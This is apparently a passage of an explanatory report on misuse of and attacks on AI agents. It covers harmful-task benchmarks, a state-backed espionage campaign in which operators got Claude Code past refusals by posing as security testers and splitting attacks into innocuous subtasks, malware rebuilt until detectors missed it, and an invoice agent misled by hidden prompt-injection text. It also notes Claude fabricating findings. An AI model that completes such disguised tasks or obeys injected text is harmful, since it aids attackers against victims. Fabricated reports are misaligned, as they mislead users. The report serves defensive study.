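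Tian and colleagues tested agents on a real computer in an isolated environment. Their benchmark, CUAHarm, has 52 tasks that misuse a computer and 52 harmful requests of the kind people send to chatbots. After each computer task, a program inspects the machine to check whether the agent did the harm, regardless of what it wrote. For example, if the user asked the agent to disable the firewall, the program checks whether the firewall is off. The table gives results for five of the nine models on the computer tasks.

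| Model | Refused, by typed commands | Completed, by typed commands | Refused, by screen and mouse | Completed, by screen and mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 42.3% | 59.6% | 21.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.2% | 53.8% | 42.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.8% | 59.6% | 23.1% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 57.7% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 88.5% |

Refusal rates alone would rank some of these agents backwards on safety. When the agents worked through the screen, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused twice as often as GPT-4o, yet it completed more than half of the harmful tasks and GPT-4o completed none. GPT-4o was willing to attempt tasks but lacked the ability to complete them, which is often only a temporary safeguard. When the agents used typed commands, GPT-5 had the highest refusal rate, but it completed 22 of the 23 tasks it did not refuse.

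A refusal can also come too late. An agent sometimes declines only after it has used several tools, so Andriushchenko and colleagues check every message for a refusal.

The models refused requests less reliably as agents than as chatbots. On the 52 chatbot-style requests, Claude 4 Sonnet complied with 4% as a chatbot but completed 21% as an agent. The agent's prompt, which urged it to try its best and not to give up easily, may explain part of the difference. The researchers ran each task only once, so small gaps between models mean little.

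The wholesaler can build a small test on the same pattern. The tester plays a dishonest clerk who first asks openly for a payment to his own account, then claims that a supplier has moved banks, then spreads the change and the payment over two days. The tester pairs each request with an honest version and scores the register and the bank's orders as well as the refusals. The open request should fail, but the false claim probably won't, because an honest request can have exactly the same wording. No training can teach a model to tell identical requests apart, so this result would indicate a missing control outside the model, such as a second person who confirms the change.

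### Harm in plausible steps

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger benchmark of harmful jobs that have been split into parts. Its 2,653 cases combine ten kinds of harm with ten ways of disguising it. A typical case looks like software maintenance. The agent has to find out why a program fails and fill in the missing part of a file, but the file can only be completed in a way that does something harmful, such as leaking passwords. A model then judges the whole record of the run.

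The researchers tested mostly open models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenClaw and IFlow. They report attack success rates, meaning here the share of cases in which the judge found that the agent did harm. These are the rates for four models:

| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | IFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.4% | 24.1% | 80.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 24.6% | 71.1% | 90.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.3% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
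| GLM-4.6 | 82.9% | 70.8% | 89.0% |

The harness matters, since Kimi-K2 did harm in about a quarter of cases in one harness and nine-tenths in another. But none of the three harnesses is safest for every model. Feng and colleagues write that harm rates are consistently higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, yet their figures show the opposite for Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.6. An operator worried about misuse by its staff should therefore test the exact combination of model and harness it plans to use, but a criminal who builds his own agent will choose the combination that refuses least.

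The figures are rough, since the paper gives two different overall rates, 57.8% and 43.0%, for one model in Claude Code. In addition, one of the ten disguises involves hiding instructions in files the agent reads, which is closer to prompt injection than to a harmful request.

Feng and colleagues also tested guard models, which filter requests before an agent acts on them. The best one flagged 4% of cases when given the first step alone and only 27% when given all the steps. The guards received the requested steps but not the agent's actions, so a monitor that tracks those actions might do better.

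### Espionage with a coding agent

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

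The group used two of the methods described above. Its operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. They also built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to separate instances of Claude without revealing the wider purpose. Each job looked legitimate on its own.

Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to breaking into it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace and volume of requests in its own records, so it may miss work the group did outside Claude.

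Claude's errors also hampered the group. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Such errors are a design flaw in legitimate use, and developers are working hard to remove them, so they are a poor safeguard against misuse.

The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. The agent did not need repair because it had done what its user asked.

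### Faster and cheaper, but not novel

Attackers with fewer resources have since begun working the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes state services, criminal gangs and lone activists who ran attacks through teams of agents. Two undergraduates took part in an espionage operation that targeted about fifty organisations. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not represent ordinary misuse.

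The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has a different view of the problem because victims report incidents to it. It published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on November 24, 2026. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", ready-made harnesses that security firms built to test their clients' defences, and combine them with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers.

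The agency considers the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. They exploited no new weaknesses, and the agents' tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked. However, agents search exhaustively, learn immediately from their failures and never tire, so they can now find within minutes a forgotten password that might have gone unnoticed for years. Martin reports no figures for the rise, so its size is unclear.

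Some of Anthropic's cases were novel. A French-speaking activist used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, and took over at least four sites. In the operation that included the undergraduates, one automated process found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Anthropic's and the agency's accounts are compatible if most attackers use known weaknesses and a few look for new ones. Organisations planning their defences should give more weight to the agency's account, because it covers the attacks that organisations are reporting.

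Neither account establishes how much harm the agents added. Anthropic calls this "uplift" and judges it by speed, scale and depth. Measuring it properly would require knowing what the same attackers would have managed without AI, which nobody can observe.

### Refusals and vetted access

The first remedy is to train a model to refuse harmful requests, which works best against people who ask openly. An operator can strengthen these refusals with a prompt. When Andriushchenko and colleagues told GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests, its harm score fell from 48.4% to 16.6% without a jailbreak and from 72.7% to 9.5% with one. With the jailbreak, the same instruction lowered Mistral Large 2's score only from 80.5% to 79.5%. The researchers had not adapted the jailbreak to the new instruction, so a determined user might undo some of the gain.

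Refusals are much less effective when a user lies or splits a harmful task into parts, because the model lacks the facts that would justify refusing. A stricter model also refuses more of the honest requests that look the same. Developers can partly avoid this tradeoff through vetted access, which means offering a dangerous ability only to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. The model might then help a hospital's security team with attack techniques but refuse the same request from an anonymous account.

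Vetting depends on everyone with access keeping it secure. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. He tricked one AI supplier's automated testing system into revealing its API keys, the codes that let software use a paid account, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. He never reached the model, but he used the stolen keys for further attacks.

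In the same period, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which are more capable than those the attackers used and have stricter safeguards. This may be because the safeguards worked, because attackers didn't need the stronger models, or because Anthropic missed some cases.

### Monitoring accounts

A developer that runs its model as an online service can look for patterns across many requests, which helps it detect harmful tasks that users have split into smaller ones. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that automated checks and human investigators had identified as breaking its rules on cyber misuse. About two-thirds had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

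Banning an account does not stop the person behind it from returning. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, mixing his traffic with that of the keys' owners. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took an AI key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. A ban then may cut off the customer whose key was stolen, while the attacker can switch to another key. This monitoring also does not cover people who run open models at home.

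Monitors also miss many malicious tasks. When Tian and colleagues had language models monitor the agents in CUAHarm, the monitors detected 77% of the malicious tasks on average. Having the monitors summarise each exchange and then judge the summaries together improved detection by up to 13%.

### Why most alarms are false

Because nearly all users are honest, a monitor that catches 77% of malicious sessions can still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose 100 of a service's million sessions are malicious. If the monitor catches 77 of them and also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest sessions, it raises 77 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

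In general, if *b* is the share of sessions that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of honest sessions that it flags, then the chance that an alarm is correct is

*P* = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When malicious use is rare, the false-alarm rate *f* affects the share of correct alarms far more than the detection rate *d* does. Detecting every malicious session without changing *f* would raise that share only from about 0.8% to 1%. Reducing false alarms to one in 10,000 honest sessions instead would raise it to about 44%. A developer that publishes only its detection rate therefore leaves out the more important number.

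Checking the 10,076 alarms at five minutes each would take about 840 hours. Automatically banning every flagged user would save that time but shut out thousands of honest users.

A developer can detect malicious use more accurately by judging accounts instead of individual sessions. Suppose each account has 20 sessions and the 100 malicious sessions come from five accounts. If the developer investigates only accounts with at least three alarms, it will almost certainly include all five. About 50 of the 49,995 honest accounts will also reach three alarms by chance, so about one in eleven investigated accounts will be malicious. An attacker can respond by spreading the work over many accounts.

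This calculation wrongly assumes that false alarms are spread randomly among honest users. Someone who tests clients' security for a living sends requests every day that look like attacks, and will trigger three false alarms in the first week, while an accountant may never trigger one.

The wholesaler doesn't need a detector of this kind. If its suppliers change banks 200 times a year, a second employee can call to verify every change. When a dangerous action is rare and takes little effort to check, checking every case avoids the problem of false alarms.

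### Removing hacking material from training

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights cannot monitor users later, so it has to reduce dangerous abilities before release. One way is to leave the relevant material out of training. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro and, unusually, published a measurement of the effect.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

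| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. A model that gets better at programming apparently also gets better at exploiting programs, even without training in it. Attackers can also try again after a failure.

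The model could still do ordinary work after the removal. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Constantin gives no score on that test for the model before the removal, so the effect on ordinary coding is unknown.

Removing material is most useful if other developers do it too. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and DeepSeek's open model had the higher score. Anyone who prefers DeepSeek's model can download it, and nobody can recall either model. A skilled user could also retrain Kimi on the removed material.

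### Defences among likely victims

Protecting potential victims works whichever model an attacker uses and however they obtained it. Britain's cyber agency believes that good security practice would have prevented nearly every attack it has seen. This means installing updates promptly, deleting unused accounts, and finding forgotten keys before an attacker does. Agents also try many things during an attack, so an organisation that monitors its own network has a good chance of noticing them.

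This advice gets harder to follow as attacks speed up. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the agency expects a surge of urgent updates as AI finds more flaws. A firm that used to install updates monthly may have to install them weekly, and each update can break something. The agency also warns that future attack frameworks may be harder to detect.

Software that recognises known malware is becoming somewhat less useful. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, then rewrote and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Limits on access can help even when defenders don't recognise the attacker's tools, because a stolen password is less useful if it opens only one system or if the login also requires a physical key.

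Anthropic advises organisations that use agents to guard their AI keys as carefully as any other credentials for live systems, and to buy access only from authorised sellers. One gang offered cheap access to Claude, secretly supplied a different model and stole its customers' logins. The wholesaler might be tempted by a similar discount and could end up paying for someone else's attacks.

### The cost to security work

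People who defend computers use many of the same techniques as attackers. They scan networks, write code that exploits a flaw to prove it is real, and take malware apart. A refusal, a false alarm or a gap in the model's training can therefore stop a defender as easily as it stops an attacker.

Anthropic justifies releasing such models by arguing that the abilities behind the espionage campaign are also crucial for defence. Its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting the company. If criminals can download an open model that solves more than 80% of Moonshot's hacking tasks, strict limits on a closed model hinder them less than they hinder a hospital's security team that follows the rules.

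The argument is weaker for abilities that open models don't yet have. In those cases, a refusal may be the only thing that keeps an attacker from getting help, and even a few months' delay gives software makers time to fix flaws. Martin reports that David Chismon, a technology chief at Britain's cyber agency, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. That favours restricting the newest abilities at first while giving vetted defenders early access.

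Vetting also has to be quick, because a security team responding to a break-in can't wait two weeks for a developer to approve its account. Small organisations often have no security team that could apply, so the wholesaler would probably depend on an outside firm that already has access.

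## Finding the cause after an incident

A test starts from a suspected source of harm, whereas an investigation starts from a loss. Suppose a supplier phones the wholesaler about an unpaid invoice, and the accounts department finds that the agent sent the €40,000 to an account nobody recognises. An outsider, the model, a clerk or a bad rule could be responsible. The wholesaler can look for the cause in this order:

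1. Stop the agent without deleting anything.
2. Copy the evidence to a place the agent cannot change.
3. Rebuild the sequence of inputs and actions.
4. List the possible causes.
5. Replay the task with one factor changed at a time.

A replay runs a recorded task again to see whether the failure recurs. It is possible only if somebody has kept the records.

### Preserving the evidence

Staff can stop the agent quickly by withdrawing its permission to make payments and edit the register, then pausing it. Restarting it could destroy evidence. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) points out that manipulated text may exist in an agent's prompt only before or during a run, and recommends storing everything the model read in a tamper-proof form. The wholesaler should also ask the model's developer to keep its logs and to keep the same model version available for replays.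 OpenAI did not keep the same version available after the Hugging Face incident.

Nobody should ask the agent to collect the evidence, since a compromised agent might alter its own logs. A person should copy at least these records:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| System prompt and user requests | Which rules applied, and who asked for what |
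| Retrieved content, as original files | Whether the agent read something a clerk would not notice |
| Tool calls, with inputs and replies | Which action changed the account, and when |
| Permissions at the time | What the agent could do, whether or not its task required it |
| Approvals | Who approved which action, and what they could see |
| Memory and register, with past versions | Whether a false entry came from an earlier job |

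The original invoice is important because the text extracted from it would include the fraudster's note but would not show that the note was too small for a clerk to read.

The wholesaler should keep its own copies, because other companies may delete theirs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing. The EU's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even six months may be too short if an attacker plants false memories gradually.

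### The agent's own explanation

The model has no stored memory of how it chose to make the payment. If asked why, it will answer at once and probably sound convincing, but it is writing a plausible explanation from the log, much as it would for another agent's log. The fraudster's note may also influence the explanation if it is still in the prompt.

Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, because nobody had yet asked it to justify the action. Ezell and colleagues caution that even this reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Investigators can use both to decide what to test.

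### Listing the possible causes

The four sorting questions give a first list of possible causes. Ezell and colleagues offer a more detailed list, divided into system factors (such as training or a faulty harness), contextual factors (such as a malicious email or an unclear task) and cognitive errors (such as overlooking a warning). They use "cognitive" only to describe visible failures, without assuming that the model thinks as a person does. One incident can have causes of all three kinds.

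They apply the list to EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. The public record established that the email caused the leak and that the harness failed to stop it. But Copilot might have mistaken the instructions for a genuine request, or recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. Choosing between these explanations would require the activity logs and the model's reasoning, which Microsoft had not published.

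### Replaying the wrong payment

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a completed record cannot separate a cause from something that happened alongside it. For example, an invoice might contain a hidden note that the model ignored, while the money went to the wrong place because the supplier had two accounts. To find out whether the note was the cause, the wholesaler has to remove it and run the task again.

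The replay should start just before the agent opened the invoice, with the register, mailbox and memory as they were then, and with a dummy bank. If it started just before the payment, the agent would already have entered the fraudster's account and marked it as verified, so it would probably make the wrong payment again even without the note. Shah (2026) makes the general point in *Causal Agent Replay* that an agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one where it carries it out.

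Suppose the wholesaler replays the task 40 times under each of four conditions. In the fourth, the harness rejects payments to any account not on an allow-list that only staff can edit. The numbers are invented.

| Condition | Wrong payments in 40 replays |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 26 (65%) |
| Hidden text removed | 1 (2.5%) |
| Another model | 22 (55%) |
| Payee allow-list added | 0, although the agent attempted the payment in 25 |

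Removing the hidden text stopped all but one of the wrong payments. If the text had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance far less than once in a million experiments, so the attack triggered the loss. The record of the remaining wrong payment is still worth reading. If the visible part of the invoice also gave the new account number, the agent may sometimes accept a new number even without the hidden text.

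With the other model, the number of wrong payments fell only from 26 to 22. The second model's true rate could be anywhere from about 31 percentage points lower than the first's to 11 points higher. The wholesaler therefore cannot tell which model is safer, but it knows that both are vulnerable to the attack. A third model might resist it.

The allow-list blocked the payment because the agent could no longer pay accounts it had itself entered in the register. The agent still attempted the payment about as often as before, so the model was no harder to mislead. The loss therefore had two causes: an attack that triggered the payment and permissions broad enough to let it go through.

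### What zero failures in 40 replays can show

As in the earlier tests, a count of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If each replay independently has a probability *p* of ending in a wrong payment, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing none in 40 falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 40 ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/40, or 7.5%, compared with the exact answer of 7.2%. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three: after *n* trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

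The evidence about the allow-list is weaker still. In 15 of the 40 replays the agent never attempted the payment, so the list had nothing to block. It blocked the payment in the other 25, which puts an upper bound of about 12% on its failure rate. More replays would lower that bound slowly and at some expense. Because the list is ordinary code, a tester can learn more by reading it and sending the payment tool thousands of requests to pay unlisted accounts, without involving the model.

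### Checking that the replay is faithful

A replay can look exact and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state several times and continued it with a fixed program instead of a model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20%. The saved states did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers also restored that position, all 24 matched the original run.

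Investigators should compare copies with the original, because comparing them only with one another can miss an error they all share. Comparing only final outcomes could also miss it, since none of the differences in this experiment changed the final score. Nobody has measured whether such small differences would alter a model's behaviour.

It may be impossible to repeat a run exactly when a developer hosts the model, because the same prompt can produce different answers. The wholesaler can instead check that its tools return the recorded replies to the recorded requests, and then compare failure rates. If the wrong payment had recurred in none of the 40 unchanged replays, the reconstruction would probably be missing something, or the original payment was a rare event. Either way, the wholesaler could have learned little from the other three conditions.

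The unchanged replays also serve as a control, since an agent may succeed on a second try without any repair. Such a control is needed for methods like the one in *CausalFlow* (2026), which treats a step as a cause if at least one of several replacement steps turns the failure into a success. The more replacements an investigator tries, the more likely one is to succeed by luck. Removing the note also shortens the prompt, so a careful investigator would add a condition that replaces the note with harmless text of the same length.

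Changing one factor at a time can still miss overlapping causes. If two invoices in the mailbox contained the same note, removing only one might change nothing. Shah's method changes steps in combination and divides responsibility for the failure among them. In a simulated system where two steps jointly caused the failure, the method scored those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step almost zero. Shah validated the method only on simulated systems, and the number of combinations grows quickly as runs get longer.

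### Patterns that point to another source

Misalignment is more likely if the model still makes the wrong payment without any suspicious content and, as in the deadline test, breaks a clear rule despite having the facts. It is more likely still if another model given the same facts waits for the phone call. The usual error is to treat any unwelcome choice as a sign of a bad disposition. *Propensity Inference* (2026) describes a test of whether a model reports its parent company's apparent espionage to someone who claims to work for the US Department of Justice. Some would call reporting it misaligned, but a well-intentioned model might do it too. Excluding the study's four most ambiguous environments greatly reduced some of the measured effects of goal instructions and goal conflict.

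With malicious use, the payment recurs in replay with every model, even with all outside content removed, and stops only when the user's request changes. Replay cannot establish what the user intended, because a dishonest clerk and one deceived by a fraudster on the phone may type the same words. Investigators need evidence from outside the agent, such as phone records and the name on the receiving account. Before accusing the clerk, they should also check whether somebody stole his login.

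A failure is a plain design flaw if it recurs with honest content, an honest request and several models, and stops when the builder supplies a missing rule or fact. In the sister company's case, adding registration numbers to the register would stop it. An investigator can nearly always find some permission that was too wide and may stop looking once it is fixed, which leaves any attacker who was also involved free to try another route.

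### Automated labels for source, failure and harm

Reading long records takes time, so researchers have trained models to do it. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, introduced models that read a full run and label where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. For the doctored invoice, the labels might be indirect prompt injection, over-privileged action and financial harm. Separate labels help prevent the common mistake of treating prompt injection (a source) and unauthorised access (a result) as rival explanations.

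The laboratory generated more than 100,000 synthetic runs, choosing a combination of source, failure and harm for each, and filtered out about half. It tested the models on ATBench, which has 500 runs, half of them unsafe. All 500 were made in the same way, but with tools absent from the training data. *AgentDoG2* (2026) extends the scheme to 18 sources, 21 kinds of failure and 11 kinds of harm. Its test, ATBench-Pro, has 1,000 much longer runs, averaging 49 tool calls each. The table gives the share of correct labels on unsafe runs.

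| Test and model | Source | Failure | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (500 runs), AgentDoG 4B | 82.0% | 32.4% | 58.4% |
| ATBench (500 runs), best general model for each label | 41.6% | 22.4% | 38.0% |
| ATBench-Pro, AgentDoG2 4B | 39.7% | 38.3% | 47.7% |
| ATBench-Pro, GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.7% | 40.8% | 47.0% |

The specialised training helped a lot on the first test, but those runs came from the same process as the training data. On the longer runs, the small specialised model did about as well as GPT-6.1 Sol and cost less. Neither model can have got all three labels right in more than about 40% of cases. A companion AgentDoG model separated safe runs from unsafe ones with 92.8% accuracy on ATBench, so recognising that something went wrong is much easier than explaining it.

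The original labels also don't fully match the four sources of harm. Hallucination, poor reasoning and misalignment with the task share one label, "inherent agent or LLM failures". None of the eight source labels covers a badly written payment rule, so an investigator would still have to distinguish a design flaw from a fault in the model.

AgentDoG can also point to the step that influenced an action. It measures how much more likely the action becomes when each step is added to the preceding record:

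Δᵢ = log π(*a* | steps 1 to *i*) − log π(*a* | steps 1 to *i* − 1)

Here *a* is the action and π is the probability a model gives it. In one example that resembles the sister company's case, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei, but the contact list has three people with that name. The agent assumes the user means a coworker and pays him. AgentDoG ranked this assumption among the three most influential steps, but the untrained base model picked the message confirming the payment, which arrived only afterwards. The scores come from the diagnosing model's probabilities, so they may not show what influenced a different model running the agent.

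### Finding the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the problem that most later work has tried to solve, which is to find the earliest decisive error in a failed run. An error is decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the failures and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

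Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on the same benchmark:

| Model | Right step, short logs (about 9 steps) | Right step, long logs (about 29 steps) | Right agent, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 78.6% |
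| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 82.1% |

Judging by the percentages, the researchers used only 28 long logs, so the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in choosing the right step is a single log. Zheng and colleagues also found that small open models' activations contained more information about the failing step than their answers did. On short logs, Qwen 7B chose the right step 12.7% of the time when asked directly, while a probe trained on its activations reached 47.6%.

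Better records help too. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with records of everything the agents had read as well as what they wrote. Their best method identified the step that caused the failure in about 17% of cases from the outputs alone and in 30.3% with the full records. Letting it rerun parts of the task raised the figure to 33.3%. They judged that at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When dataset cannot be reliably explained from the agents' outputs.

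These scores measure agreement with human labels, which a crude rule can sometimes match. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, cite a finding that always naming the last step counts as correct 67 to 96% of the time on some existing benchmarks. *ReplayRCA* instead tests whether a diagnosis helps the agent succeed. The diagnosing model chooses one step and a replacement action, and the original agent continues from there five times. The diagnosis is scored by the success rate of these runs minus the success rate when the agent's original action is kept and the run is continued in the same way.

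They tested 13 models on 62 failures in a simulated back office, where agents issued refunds and corrected stock records. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra came eighth and Claude Fable 5.1 twelfth, though Fable ran below its highest reasoning setting and no difference between any two models was statistically reliable. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. A successful replacement shows where somebody could have saved the run, which may be later than the original mistake. For example, stopping the payment at the last moment would save the €40,000 but wouldn't reveal why the agent trusted the invoice.

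Automated diagnosis is accurate enough to suggest which steps to replay first, especially when the record is too long for staff to read closely, but not to decide who is to blame.

### What an incident report should contain

Other companies can learn from an incident only if the report describes more than the damage. Ezell and colleagues recommend that the report identify the exact model and system version, the non-sensitive settings, and the tools involved. It should also include the relevant parts of the activity log, with private details removed. The developer and operator should keep the full logs, a history of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before, during and after the incident. They should give these records to investigators on request.

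Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to propose a fuller list for security incidents. It adds everything the agent read from or wrote to memory, messages between agents, and the chain of delegation from the person or agent that started the task. It also separates the tools and autonomy the agent had from those it used. A report on the wholesaler's incident would record that the agent had permission to edit the register at any time and used it after reading the invoice. Another company could then check for the same permission before suffering a similar loss.

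More detail makes a report more useful but also more dangerous to publish. It may expose personal data or trade secrets, and an attacker could cause an incident to force a company to disclose them. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest standard categories instead of free text for published reports, with more detail reserved for investigators and courts. Broad categories would protect the wholesaler's suppliers, but another company reading "payment error" would learn almost nothing about the hidden note.

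The law does not yet fill this gap. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents since August 2, 2026, but lawmakers have postponed the main requirements for those systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The duty to report also depends on whether harm occurred, not on whether somebody compromised the agent. If the allow-list had been in place from the start, the attack would have failed and nobody would have had to report it. Pustozerova and colleagues cite European aviation as evidence that the law can require reports without punishing the people who make them. Aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with protection for those people.

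Neither proposed list includes replay results. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would require them, or a validated substitute, for any claim that something in an agent's history caused its failure. The wholesaler could meet much of that standard in a few lines by reporting the four conditions, the number of replays and wrong payments in each, and how closely the replays matched the original run.

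## Choosing remedies and deciding who carries them out

After the replays, the wholesaler had two causes to address: the hidden text in the invoice and the permissions that let the payment through. It could buy a filter, switch models or keep an allow-list, but it probably can't afford to do everything at once. A remedy for one source of harm can also affect the others, sometimes for the worse.

### What each remedy does to each source

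The entries below are judgements about the invoice agent, based on how each remedy works. "Worse" includes harm from legitimate work the agent no longer does. For example, an unpaid supplier may stop delivering.

| Remedy | Design flaws | Attacks | Misalignment | Malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer written rules | Helps: supplies the missing rule | Little effect: a false invoice can appear to satisfy the rule | Helps partly: some models still break rules they understand | No effect: the clerk can lie about the phone call |
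| More capable model | Helps: fewer misreadings | Either: it may spot the fraud or carry it out better | Either: it understands rules better but also finds more ways around them | Worse: it completes more of what a thief wants |
| Training to follow the user closely | Helps: fewer misread requests | Helps: a stranger's text has less influence | Helps: fewer unwanted aims | Worse: it does what the thief asks |
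| Training to refuse harmful requests | Worse: it refuses some honest work | Little effect: the doctored invoice looks routine | Little effect: nobody asked for the false verification | Helps: stops people who ask openly |
| Corrected training reward | No effect: the payment rule is still ambiguous | No effect: the invoice still deceives the model | Helps: stops reinforcing the shortcut | No effect: the clerk still lies |
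| Filter on incoming documents | Worse: it may withhold facts the agent needs | Helps: stops crude attacks | No effect: the fault is in the model | No effect: the clerk types his request directly |
| Fixed plan that documents can't change | Worse: the agent can't adapt to an unexpected credit note | Helps: hidden text can't add a step | Little effect: the same model writes the plan | No effect: the clerk's request determines the plan |
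| Least privilege | Helps: fewer errors can reach the register | Helps: the attacker gains less | Helps: the model can't mark accounts as verified | Helps, if the clerk lacks that access too |
| Loss cap | Helps: limits large errors | Helps: limits each theft | Helps: limits each false payment | Helps: limits each theft |
| Confirmation by a second employee | Helps: a phone call exposes the wrong account | Helps: the real supplier denies the change | Helps: staff make and record the call | Helps, unless two employees collude |

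Least privilege, loss caps and a second employee's confirmation help against all four sources because they restrict payments regardless of who or what caused the request. But they don't remove the cause. An agent that misreads invoices will keep doing so under a loss cap, and clerks will have to keep correcting its errors.

A remedy marked "worse" may still be worth having. If a filter stops one fraud a year and delays three invoices, the wholesaler will be glad to have it. But if it delays thirty invoices a day, the clerks will probably switch it off.

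### Obedience, competence and misuse

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung explain why the conflict between making AI obedient and preventing its misuse is hard to avoid. Alignment techniques make systems predictable and useful, and people can't carry out a harmful plan with a system that behaves unpredictably. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are writing about artificial general intelligence, hypothetical AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work, but they think current systems might face a milder form of the conflict.

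The severity of the conflict depends partly on whose goals the developer aligns the system with. A system that serves only whoever is typing gives no weight to anyone else's interests, but one that serves a wider group can take them into account. For example, an invoice agent that puts the wholesaler's interests above the clerk's could refuse when the clerk openly asks for a payment to his own account. His lie about the phone call would still fool it.

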